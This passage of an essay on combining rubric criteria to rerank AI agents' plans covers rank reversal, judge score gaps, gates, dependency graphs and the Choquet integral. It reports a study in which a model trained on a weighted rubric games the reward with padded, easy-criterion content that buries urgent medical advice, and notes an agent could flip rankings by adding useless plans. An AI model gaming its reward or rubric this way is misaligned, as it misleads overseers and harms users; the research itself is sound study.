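Some ranking methods rescale each criterion to the current candidates, giving 0 to the worst plan on that criterion and 1 to the best. For the two database plans, A with (8, 4) and B with (4, 8), A gets 1 on speed and 0 on ease of reversal, and B gets the opposite. The agent then drafts a third plan that scores (0, 4). This plan is useless because it is no better than A or B on either criterion and much slower than both.

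| Plan | Original scores | Total without the third plan | Total with the third plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | (4, 8) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Third plan | (0, 4) | – | 0 |

B now beats A. Adding the third plan widened the speed scale from four points to eight, which moved B's speed score of 4 from the bottom of the scale to the middle. One original point of speed used to add 0.15 to the total and now adds 0.075, while a point of reversal still adds 0.1.

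The weights stayed at 0.6 and 0.4. Keeping the original exchange rate would have required weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and A would then have won by 0.75 to 0.625. A reranker that combines fixed weights with this kind of rescaling therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a third option shouldn't change the preference between two others. An agent that drafts its own plans could change the winner by adding a plan that nobody would pick.

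### The dispute over rank reversal

Decision analysts have argued about such reversals for over forty years, mostly in debates about the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. In this method, people compare options two at a time on each criterion and state how many times better one is than the other. The standard version converts these answers into scores that add up to 1 on each criterion, then takes a weighted sum of each option's scores.

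Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of one option could change the order of the others. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, give a similar example with three equally weighted criteria. The first option scores (1, 9, 8), the second (9, 1, 9) and the third (1, 1, 1). When each score is divided by the total for its criterion and the results are averaged, the second option leads the first by 0.47 to 0.45. After a copy of the second option is added, the first leads by 0.37 to 0.29. The copy raises the total on the first criterion, where the second option is strong, from 11 to 20, so each point there loses nearly half its value. It adds only 1 to the total on the second criterion, where the second option is weak.

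Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the sum. Saaty and Luis Vargas replied with a case in which the new option matched an existing one on two criteria but had the highest score on the third. That score became the new divisor for the third criterion, and the order reversed again. Belton and Gear answered in 1985 that the analyst should also have changed the weights, the same correction that would have kept A ahead of B.

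In *The legitimacy of rank reversal* (1984), Saaty and Vargas also defended reversals in principle. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker repeat the standard illustration in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2009). A woman slightly prefers one of two hats, but when she discovers that the shop has a second copy of it, she buys the other hat to avoid meeting someone wearing the same one. Saaty and colleagues recommend dividing the options' scores by their sum when uniqueness matters and by the best score when it doesn't. They add that the order of existing options won't change if the best score in the first set remains the divisor and later options are allowed to exceed 1.

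Schoner replies that a buyer who values scarcity should include it as a criterion. Otherwise the arithmetic treats any two options with equal scores as copies. Someone might prefer tennis to golf, discover hiking, rate it the same as tennis on enjoyment and exercise, and then find golf ranked first. Schoner accepts a reversal when the new option brings information. A buyer who sees a BMW on the list may realize that handling matters, and will still care about it after crossing the BMW off. When a reversal is unjustified, removing the extra option restores the old order.

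For a reranker, Schoner's argument is stronger. A company moving its database once gains nothing from a plan being unique, and a language model asked for several plans may well write two that are nearly the same. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues more mildly that reversals don't invalidate the method but do limit the situations it suits. Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, reviewed 130 articles on rank reversal, 99 of them about Saaty's method, and called the debate long and unresolved. James Dyer, one of the critics they cover, asked that the weights and the scores always refer to the same range. People may find that hard, since *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that weights from Saaty's method responded less to the range than swing or trade-off weights did.

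The numbers assigned to people's answers can also change a ranking, even when the options stay the same. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) examines a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared features of a space habitat in pairs. The analysts counted "more important" as a ratio of 2. Using the same answers for six of the features, Mazurek and Calvo found that trash removal ranked above a table for the room at a ratio of 2 but below it at a ratio of 6. When the weights were calculated from geometric means instead, the two features tied at every ratio. A developer who has a language model compare rubric criteria in pairs must also choose an arbitrary ratio if the model answers only "more important" or "equally important".

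### The judge's score gap

AI judges can change the exchange rate without any deliberate rescaling. Many systems score a criterion by how much more probable the judge finds "Yes" than "No", and a judge may be far more decisive about some criteria than others. In November 2026, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, defined a criterion's reward gain as the difference between two averages, the judge's mean score for answers that satisfy the criterion and its mean score for answers that don't:

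$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{satisfied}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{not satisfied}]$$

Here $D_k$ is the judge's score on criterion *k*. If the stated weight is $w_k$, the effective weight is $w_k \Delta_k$, where $\Delta_k$ is the gap for that criterion. Suppose one criterion has a weight of 0.6 and a gap of 5, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a gap of 20. Their effective weights are 3 and 8, so the criterion with the lower stated weight counts more than twice as much as the other. Gaps vary this widely in practice. For one small judge, Mistral-7B, the average gap was about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

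Ranking mostly got worse when Fan and colleagues applied the obvious correction, which is to rescale each criterion so that all the gaps are equal. They rescaled using the true labels, which a working system wouldn't have. They tested three ways of scoring on two datasets, and the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell in five of the six cases. With the judge's raw scores on the first dataset, it fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

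The score difference between a better and a worse answer can be split into three parts. The first depends on how many more criteria the better answer satisfies. The second depends on whether the criteria that only the better answer satisfies have larger gaps than those that only the worse one satisfies. The third is noise in the judge's scores. Unequal gaps can therefore help or hurt the ranking. The judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the gaps favored the better answer and 86.4% when they favored the worse one. Equalizing the gaps removes the second part but increases the noise, because scores on a criterion with a small gap have to be multiplied by a large number, which also multiplies their errors.

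Fan and colleagues propose capping extreme scores instead. Their method sorts all the scores in the current group of answers into a low cluster and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. The capped scores ranked more answer sets entirely correctly than the raw scores did in all four combinations of judge and dataset. The largest improvement was from 37.0% to 42.1%.

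But the limits come from the current candidates, so this method has the same weakness as the stretched scales. Suppose two plans score (20, 0) and (8, 9) on equally weighted criteria. The limits are 8 and 20, the capped scores are (20, 8) and (8, 9), and the first plan wins 28 to 17. Now add a plan that scores −20 on both criteria. The limits become −20 and 8.5, the original plans' capped scores become (8.5, 0) and (8, 8.5), and the second plan wins 16.5 to 8.5.

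Fan and colleagues defined the correct order of answers by how many criteria each one satisfies, so their accuracy figures measure how well a method recovers an equally weighted count. They found that the benchmark's official importance weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings, but this can't establish whether those weights match what people care about, because the test counts every criterion equally.

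### Choosing, matching and judging one at a time

Weights also depend on what a person is asked to do. In a choice task, the engineer picks plan A or plan B. In a matching task, the analyst leaves one number blank, such as plan B's speed, and asks the engineer what value would make the two plans equally good. If the engineer answers 6 and B's actual speed is 4, then A should be the better plan. If the same weights applied in both tasks, the engineer would also pick A in the choice task.

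Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988, online edition 2012) found in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* that the weight people give a criterion often depends on how the question is asked. In one problem, most people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over a cheaper one. When others did a matching task, filling in a cost that would make the programs equally attractive, most answers implied a preference for the cheaper one. Choices favor the option that is better on the most important criterion, a pattern known as the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the comparison to other tasks and found that judgments of how strongly people preferred an option resembled choices, judgments of what it was worth in money resembled matching, and ratings fell in between.

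One explanation, from *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, is that choosing requires people to tell options apart, and the most important criterion gives them a reason to do so. Matching requires them to make the options equal, which draws attention to the size of the trade-off. It's less clear that the weights themselves change. Mellers and colleagues also found that people ordered gambles differently when rating them than when pricing them, but their data didn't fit the theory of shifting weights. A theory in which people use a different process for each task fit better.

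A rubric with weights taken from matching questions will probably give the most important criterion less weight than the same people give it when they make choices. Asking people for weights directly could make this worse, because Fischer found that direct ratings and swing weights gave the most important criterion less weight than trade-off questions did.

The weight people give a criterion also depends on whether they see the options together. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee described an experiment with two secondhand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one, but people who saw only one would pay more for the intact one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little influence until they can compare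 it with another, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. A judge who reads each plan separately may give too little weight to figures that are hard to interpret without a comparison, such as a rollback time of 40 minutes.

### Choices that people don't remember making

Letting people choose and then asking them why may not avoid these problems. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI responses in each trial and explained their choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

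Participants' explanations matter most for anyone writing a rubric. One participant compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and chose the one that pointed to an association with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". A developer who turned such explanations into criteria and weights could produce a rubric that favors what the participant had rejected.

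The experiment doesn't show that people have no preferences. The participants had little reason to care about these answers, and they couldn't see the original pair when they wrote their explanations. Some participants who reported nothing wrong still described the response they had actually chosen. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time. An engineer who will be affected by the database move would probably notice a swap more often than someone labeling strangers' chats.

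Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, including older ones such as GPT-4o mini. After a model had picked a response and explained why, Wu calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some models seem to have relied on rereading their own reasons. When DeepSeek-R1 had given its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure was far more effective, leading the median model to change its choice in 91.4% of trials.

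Language models also give inconsistent answers when nobody misleads them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) gave six models a description of what a user wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. It asked them how much the user would pay for each item, and how much the price of one item would have to change for the user to find two equally attractive. The two kinds of answer should agree. If one flight is worth $400 to a traveler and another is worth $340, and both cost $300, the second should need a $60 discount to be equally attractive.

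Ford and colleagues let each item have any value and assumed nothing about how its features combine, so their test was much more lenient than fitting a weighted rubric. For five of the models, no set of values fitted the answers in any of the nine combinations of setting and user. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6, no set of values fitted in four of the nine. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotel rooms.

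Most of these errors were too small to change which option ranked higher. The two kinds of question produced clearly opposite preferences in one to six of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. A reranker uses only the order, so the errors would often not affect it, but the hotel errors are large enough to distort any weights calculated from the prices. Ford and colleagues tested no people, so it isn't known whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for, or which kind of question gives answers closer to what those users want.

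## Criteria whose value depends on other criteria

A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that a plan can make up for failing one criterion by doing well on others, however carefully someone chooses the weights. People often want this. For example, a company may accept a slower database migration if it costs less. But it probably wouldn't accept a migration without a backup just because the agent had kept a neat log.

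Two criteria are complements if meeting one makes the other worth more. An easy way back to the old server and a check for corrupted records are complements, because the engineer can use the check to decide when to go back. Two criteria are substitutes if meeting one makes the other worth less. A full backup and a live copy on a second server are substitutes, since the company could recover its data from either. A gate is a criterion that a plan must meet before certain others count. For example, making a backup is a gate for testing the backup. A veto is a gate on the whole plan, so a plan that fails it is rejected whatever its other merits.

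Let $V(1,0)$ be the value of a plan that meets the first of two criteria but not the second. The criteria are complements if

$$V(1,1) - V(0,1) \ >\ V(1,0) - V(0,0)$$

and substitutes if the left side is smaller. In a sum, both sides equal the first criterion's weight.

An engineer's ranking of these four plans can't show which case applies, because some pair of weights will fit any ranking in which meeting a criterion always helps. The interaction appears only when the engineer trades a criterion against something else, such as time. For example, the number of extra days the engineer would spend to get an easy way back may depend on whether the plan includes the check.

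### An essential backup

Suppose a rubric for the database move gives a weight of 3 to making a backup and 1 to each of eight minor criteria, such as notifying users and keeping a log. One plan has no backup but passes all eight minor criteria, so it scores 8/11, or 0.73. Another has the backup and passes four of the minor criteria, so it scores 7/11, or 0.64. The agent would carry out the plan with no backup because it has the higher score.

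A gate corrects this by multiplying the total by 0 when the backup is missing and by 1 when it is present. The scores then become 0 and 0.64.

A larger weight would also work. With a weight above 4 on the backup, the second plan wins, and with a weight above 8, any plan with a backup beats every plan without one. A sum can therefore represent the engineer's preference, and the weight of 3 was too low. But the rubric's author would have to raise that weight whenever they added minor criteria. A sum also picks a winner even when none of the agent's plans includes a backup. A veto would reject them all, and the agent could then draft more plans or ask for help.

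Fixed weights fail when only some of the other criteria depend on having a backup. Suppose the engineer cares more about testing the backup than about notifying users when there is a backup. Without one, the test is worthless, but notifying users still helps. Testing would need a larger weight than notification when there is a backup and a smaller one when there isn't, so these preferences violate preferential independence.

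### Training on a weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) examines what a language model learns when its reward lets points on some criteria make up for failures on others. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. An AI judge marked each answer against a checklist, typically of 20 to 30 criteria, and the weighted total was the reward.

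The researchers tracked two scores, both out of 100. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria that come with each question in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that practicing physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

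Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion was that the referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The researchers attribute this to rubrics that can give easy and hard criteria the same credit. A reminder to drink water may add as much to the total as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and the model can produce the reminder far more reliably. The model can therefore raise its reward most easily by adding content that meets the easy criteria.

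Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{i \in g} q_i}{\sum_g W_g}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and $W_g$ is the combined weight of the criteria in group *g*. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups, which cover recognizing an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. A language model also rewrites each group as a short paragraph with a failure clause. Under one clause, any answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails. The judge then gives one verdict for each paragraph.

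Training on this reward gave a coverage of 35.0 and an appropriateness of 36.8. The researchers also tried many variations to find out which change mattered.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
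| Weighted sum, one criterion added for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Original wording, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original wording, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length wasn't the main cause. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. But the table supports judging criteria together more strongly than it supports strict gates, because partial credit for a group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall score from a judge who had read the whole checklist.

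Larger weights didn't help either, though the test was limited. The researchers tripled the weights of the critical criteria, which made up only 13.5% of all criteria, and gave no credit for formatting, duplicate items or needless tests. If all the original weights had been equal, the critical criteria would then have carried about 38% of the available points, so an answer could still get most of its score from other criteria. In the backup example, the critical weight had to exceed all the minor weights combined.

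The researchers also kept the ordinary sum and added one criterion, requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as regrouping did. The result complicates their conclusion that summing is the weak point, because it shows that some of the damage came from what the checklist left out. They don't count the new criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

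Every trained model in the table scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained one. ProRubric still adds up the scores from its groups, so a model can gain by writing more, and the ProRubric model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Judges who compared pairs of answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric training had improved them. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also produced the scores in the table. Its agreement with a separate set of physician labels was 0.62 on a standard measure, close to the average physician's 0.65.

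The effect also depends on the subject. On a different appropriateness test, training on a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric does worse than the weighted sum when the user wants an exhaustive list. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, it scored 61.1 against 62.9 for the weighted sum, because its answers sometimes left out unusual cases.

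### From training to choosing among plans

The fall from 54.1 to 26.0 doesn't predict how badly a reranker will choose, because reranking doesn't use the scores to train the model that drafts the plans. Over 300 training steps, the judge scored about 150,000 answers, and the model being trained could learn from each one how to earn easy points. A reranker may have only eight plans to choose from.

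The researchers' test before training is more relevant. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100. Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Both changes are smaller than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing an answer. An answer that drops the main advice and names one extra item would therefore tend to score higher than the original, even before any training.

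Grouping the original criteria removed the gain from naming an item, and with ProRubric's failure clauses, the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Yet deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric, possibly because many of the answers had already failed the group that contained it and had no credit left to lose. This matters a good deal for a reranker, because gates can't separate candidates that all fail them.

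How often a reranker makes this mistake depends on how often the agent drafts a plan that lacks something essential but scores better on the other criteria. The study's researchers also trained the model to imitate a published collection of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and it scored 66.3 on appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. This is indirect evidence that using a rubric to pick the best of a few answers need not do harm, though the answers may have come from a better model. The risk grows if the agent reads the rubric before it starts, as the workers in ARCANE do, or keeps revising a plan until its score goes up.

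### Gates for essential criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use the simplest kind of gate. They label each criterion essential or additional and score an answer as

$$S = m \sum_{k} w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion *k*, from 0 to 1. The multiplier *m* is 0 if any essential score is below 0.5, or if two or more essential scores are at least 0.5 but below 1. Otherwise it is 1. An answer can therefore be slightly deficient on one essential criterion but not on two.

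Models trained this way averaged higher scores across 15 visual benchmarks than models trained only on checks of the final answer, for example 78.1 versus 76.4 with one set of training data. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the gate, because the system also checked and rescaled the criteria differently.

The rescaling would be a problem in a reranker because it depends on the other answers in the group. If every plan scores 0.9 on two essential criteria, and 0.9 is above the system's threshold, all the plans receive full marks and pass the gate. If the agent then drafts a plan that scores 1 on both, the other plans drop to 0.5 on both. This counts as two deficiencies, so their totals fall to zero.

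Gates also make a judge's mistakes more serious, because a single wrong verdict on an essential criterion can eliminate the best plan instead of slightly shifting its total, as an error on a minor criterion would. If a rubric has five essential criteria and the judge has a 95% chance of correctly passing each one, independently of the others, a plan that meets all five has only a 77% chance of passing.

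### A graph of dependencies

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* replaces the hard gate with a gradual reduction. For each rubric, a language model draws a graph in which an arrow from one criterion to another means that the second depends on the first. The judge estimates the probability $p_i$ that an answer meets criterion *i*, and the program adjusts it for every criterion *j* on which *i* depends:

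$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit for criterion *i* that remains when the answer doesn't meet criterion *j*. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when criterion *i* applies only if *j* is met. The total is the usual weighted sum with $\hat q_i$ in place of $p_i$.

Suppose a plan describes testing a backup but never clearly includes making the backup. The judge gives the test a probability of 0.9 and the backup 0.1. With a strong prerequisite, the adjusted value for the test is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. Notifying users has no arrow from the backup, so it keeps its full credit.

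This difference affects the example with eight minor criteria. If all eight strongly depended on the backup, the plan without a backup would fall from 8/11 to 1.6/11 and lose. If only two did, it would score 6.4/11 against at most 7/11 for its rival, which is uncomfortably close. An engineer who would reject any plan without a backup wants a veto, but arrows that describe true dependencies don't always produce a veto.

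The researchers trained models on several versions of this reward. On 500 HealthBench questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 with a plain sum, 54.6 with hard gates on the same graph and 62.9 with the gradual reduction. Placing the arrows at random gave 55.8, so the improvement depended on placing them correctly. Hard gates probably scored lower because the judge's errors removed credit that answers had earned. On human-labeled cases, hard gates kept 23% of the credit that should have remained, while the gradual version kept 65%. ProRubric may have avoided this problem because its judge gives one verdict for a whole group, so mistakes on separate criteria don't multiply.

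The arrows can only reduce credit, so the method cannot represent a criterion that becomes harmful in some circumstances. It also leaves out substitutes.

### The Choquet integral

Decision analysts have a more general rule, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. Its two-additive form allows interactions between pairs of criteria but not among three or more. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, who apply it to image classification, write it as

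$$C(u) = \sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<l} b_{jl} \min(u_j, u_l) + \sum_{j<l} c_{jl} \max(u_j, u_l)$$

Each $u_j$ is a score from 0 to 1. The coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1. The smaller of two scores is high only if both scores are high, so a positive $b_{jl}$ represents complements. The larger is high if either score is high, so a positive $c_{jl}$ represents substitutes.

On this scale, database plan A scores 0.8 on speed and 0.4 on ease of reversal, while plan B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose a third plan scores 0.6 on both. An engineer who regards the criteria as complements might give a weight of 0.3 to speed, 0.2 to ease of reversal and 0.5 to the smaller of the two scores. Plan A then gets 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.52. An engineer who regards them as substitutes might give the 0.5 weight to the larger score instead.

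| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Balanced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.55 and 0.45) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Complements | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Substitutes | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Speed has the same overall importance under all three rules. The usual measure is the Shapley value, which adds half of each interaction coefficient to a criterion's own weight. For speed, this is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 in both interacting versions, the same as its weight in the sum. Yet the rules rank the plans differently, so the importance of each criterion is not enough to determine the ranking.

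Under the rule for complements, a criterion's weight depends on whether the plan is weaker on that criterion than on the other. Plan A is weaker on ease of reversal, so an extra point there adds 0.7 to its score, while an extra point of speed adds 0.3. For plan B, which is weaker on speed, an extra point of ease of reversal adds 0.2 and an extra point of speed adds 0.8.

Taking logarithms of the scores before weighting them would also select the balanced plan, and the result is still a weighted sum. Unlike such a sum, the Choquet integral can represent trade-offs between two criteria that change with a third, such as the earlier preference for plan B when both plans included a check for corrupted records and for plan A when neither did. For example, it can give a weight of 0.4 to speed, 0.2 to ease of reversal, and 0.4 to the smaller of the scores for ease of reversal and the check. If the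 check scores 1 when included and 0 when absent, plan B scores higher when both plans include it (0.64 to 0.56), and plan A scores higher when neither does (0.40 to 0.32).

The rule can also reproduce the veto on plans without a backup. The backup has a weight of 3/11 on its own, and each minor criterion adds 1/11 times the smaller of its score and the backup's. The plan with no backup then scores 0, and the other still scores 7/11.

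The rule has two important limits. First, taking the smaller of two scores makes sense only if a 0.6 for speed is as good as a 0.6 for ease of reversal, whereas a sum requires only knowing how much of one makes up for a loss in the other. Second, because no coefficient is negative, a higher score on any criterion can't lower the total, so the rule can't represent how a request for approval improves a dangerous plan but makes a trivial one worse.

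### How much information each rule needs

The table shows what someone has to supply for a rubric with ten criteria.

| Rule | Numbers and labels | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 weights | Questions or choices |
| ProRubric | 10 weights and a division into 2 to 5 groups | Language model |
| Essential criteria | 10 weights, 10 labels and the thresholds | Author of the rubric |
| Dependency graph | 10 weights, about 10 arrows and 3 retention shares | Language model, with human checks |
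| Two-additive Choquet integral | 55 coefficients | Choices between whole plans |
| Unrestricted Choquet integral | 1,023 coefficients | Impractical |

The 55 coefficients consist of one for each of the ten criteria and one for each of the 45 pairs. The formula has two coefficients for each pair, but one is enough because the larger score equals the sum of both scores minus the smaller. With 30 criteria, the two-additive rule would need 465 coefficients.

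People can supply these coefficients by choosing between plans. The scores are known, so each choice is still a linear inequality in the coefficients, and the same linear programming that tests a weighted sum can test this rule. But if every plan scores higher on speed than on ease of reversal, the smaller score is always ease of reversal, and no number of choices could separate that criterion's own weight from its interaction with speed.

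Graphs and gates need far fewer choices because someone states the structure directly, but that structure may be wrong. When two people checked 180 arrows for *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, they accepted 91.7% as real dependencies and agreed with the type of 87.3% of those. They didn't look for arrows the model had missed. Of these additions, an engineer at a company with one database to move would probably have time to write and check only a short list of vetoes.

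### Kagan's additive fallacy

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about whether a factor always makes the same contribution to how right or wrong an act is. In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

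Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that one pair of cases can't support such a general conclusion. The inference assumes that if a factor matters, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise the same. Kagan traced this assumption to the idea that an act's moral status is a sum of separate effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, in other matched pairs killing seems far worse than letting die, so the same reasoning would prove the opposite. Kagan also asked why the factors should add up instead of multiplying or combining in some other way.

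A developer who sets a weight by changing one feature of one plan makes the same inference. The weight for the request for approval would be negative if the plan renamed a temporary file and positive if it deleted customer records.

For a rubric, Kagan's question about multiplication can be resolved by taking logarithms, which turn products into sums, as long as all the factors are positive. This doesn't work for a veto, which multiplies the score by zero, because zero has no logarithm.

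The main reply to Kagan is that additivity fails only when someone has described the factors badly. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz gives the example of someone who enjoys cycling and enjoys music but dislikes the two together. The list of factors omits being able to focus. Kant supposedly thought that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, and Schwarz suggests that the underlying value is getting what one deserves. Schwarz regards additivity as a rule for organizing our thinking about value, and accepts that it is compatible with any values for complete outcomes.

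*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) proves a version of that last point. Whatever values someone gives to a finite set of complete outcomes, we can choose values for their parts that add up to them. In the approval example, suppose the engineer values the four possible plans as in the second column. Brown's method creates one item for each plan, and every plan except that one passes it.

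| Plan | Value | Value of the item "is not this plan" |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial action, no request | 10 | −2 |
| Trivial action, request | 8 | 0 |
| Risky action, request | 6 | 2 |
| Risky action, no request | 0 | 8 |

The trivial action without a request passes the other three items and gets 0 + 2 + 8 = 10, and the rest work out the same way. So the sum matches the engineer's verdicts exactly, even though asking helps in one case and hurts in the other. But this rubric only restates those verdicts and gives no guidance on a fifth kind of plan.

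The earlier solution used one item against irreversible actions without approval and another against needless questions. If these have weights of 6 and 2, and an action that is easy to undo earns 4, the totals are 12, 10, 8 and 2, each 2 more than the engineer's value. A judge can also apply these items to new plans.

The criteria must keep their value in new cases. Suppose a faulty script is overwriting customer records, the only way to stop it is irreversible, and nobody is available to approve. The engineer would want the agent to act, but the criterion with the largest weight favors the plan that waits. The rubric's author can add "unless waiting would do more harm", and the weighted sum will favor the right plan until another exception turns up. Someone who already knows the right answer can always repair the description, so the reply to Kagan succeeds as a philosophical argument, but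 a reranker needs the description before the agent drafts its plans.

Redescribing criteria can also violate a condition of the theorem that derives a sum from independence. A commenter on Schwarz's essay pointed out that the theorem requires restricted solvability, which means that if one level of a criterion makes an option better than some alternative and another level makes it worse, a level in between must make the two equal. Suppose an unapproved deletion is always much worse than any number of needless questions. The possible values then fall into two groups with a gap between them, and no number of questions produces a value in the gap, so independence alone no longer guarantees that a sum exists.

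*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* tested better descriptions by writing each dependency into the criterion it affected and returning to a plain sum. Averaged over three benchmarks and two models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, a little over half of the improvement achieved by the graph, which scored 73.3. The rest of the gap may come more from judging than from addition, because the judge has to work out the same condition again for each rewritten criterion, while the graph applies a single estimate for the backup wherever it matters.

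## Weights that change with the task

The simplest way to give a test database and a hospital's patient records different priorities is to let the weights depend on the task. For a task *x* and a plan *p*, the total becomes

$$S(p \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, v_k(p)$$

Plan A scores 8 on speed and 4 on ease of reversal, while plan B scores 4 on speed and 8 on ease of reversal. For the test database, with weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on ease of reversal, plan A wins as before. For the patient records, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and plan B wins by 7.2 to 4.8.

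Within one task, the weights are fixed, so the score is still an ordinary weighted sum. It can't represent a trade-off that depends on another feature of the plan, such as whether the plan checks for corrupted records, and adding a third plan can't change the order of A and B.

Weights that change with the task can therefore reflect a risk that every plan shares, but not one that differs between plans. If the task is to delete customer records, every plan is risky, and the rubric can put a large weight on asking for approval. But if some plans delete the records and others only archive them, the same weight applies to both, even though approval matters more before a deletion.

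The simplest way to adapt a rubric to the task is to keep its criteria and change only their weights. *Focal Reward* (2026) has GPT-4o read a question and its rubric and assign each criterion a weight for that question. Other developers have the model write the criteria too. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) prompts a model for weights from 1 to 3 and for some "gate signals", criteria meant to filter out invalid answers. But the prompt's output format makes each gate signal one more weighted criterion, so the other criteria can outweigh it unless the scoring program treats it separately.

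### Inferring the context first

A request usually leaves out most of its context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), proposed that a model first infer the context, such as who is asking and why, and then judge the answers within it. They were responding to the finding that people comparing two AI answers may agree only about 65% of the time, which they attributed partly to missing context.

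The two steps split the error in two. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much better the first of two answers really is in context *c*, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate of it. If the true context is *c* and the model infers $\hat c$, then

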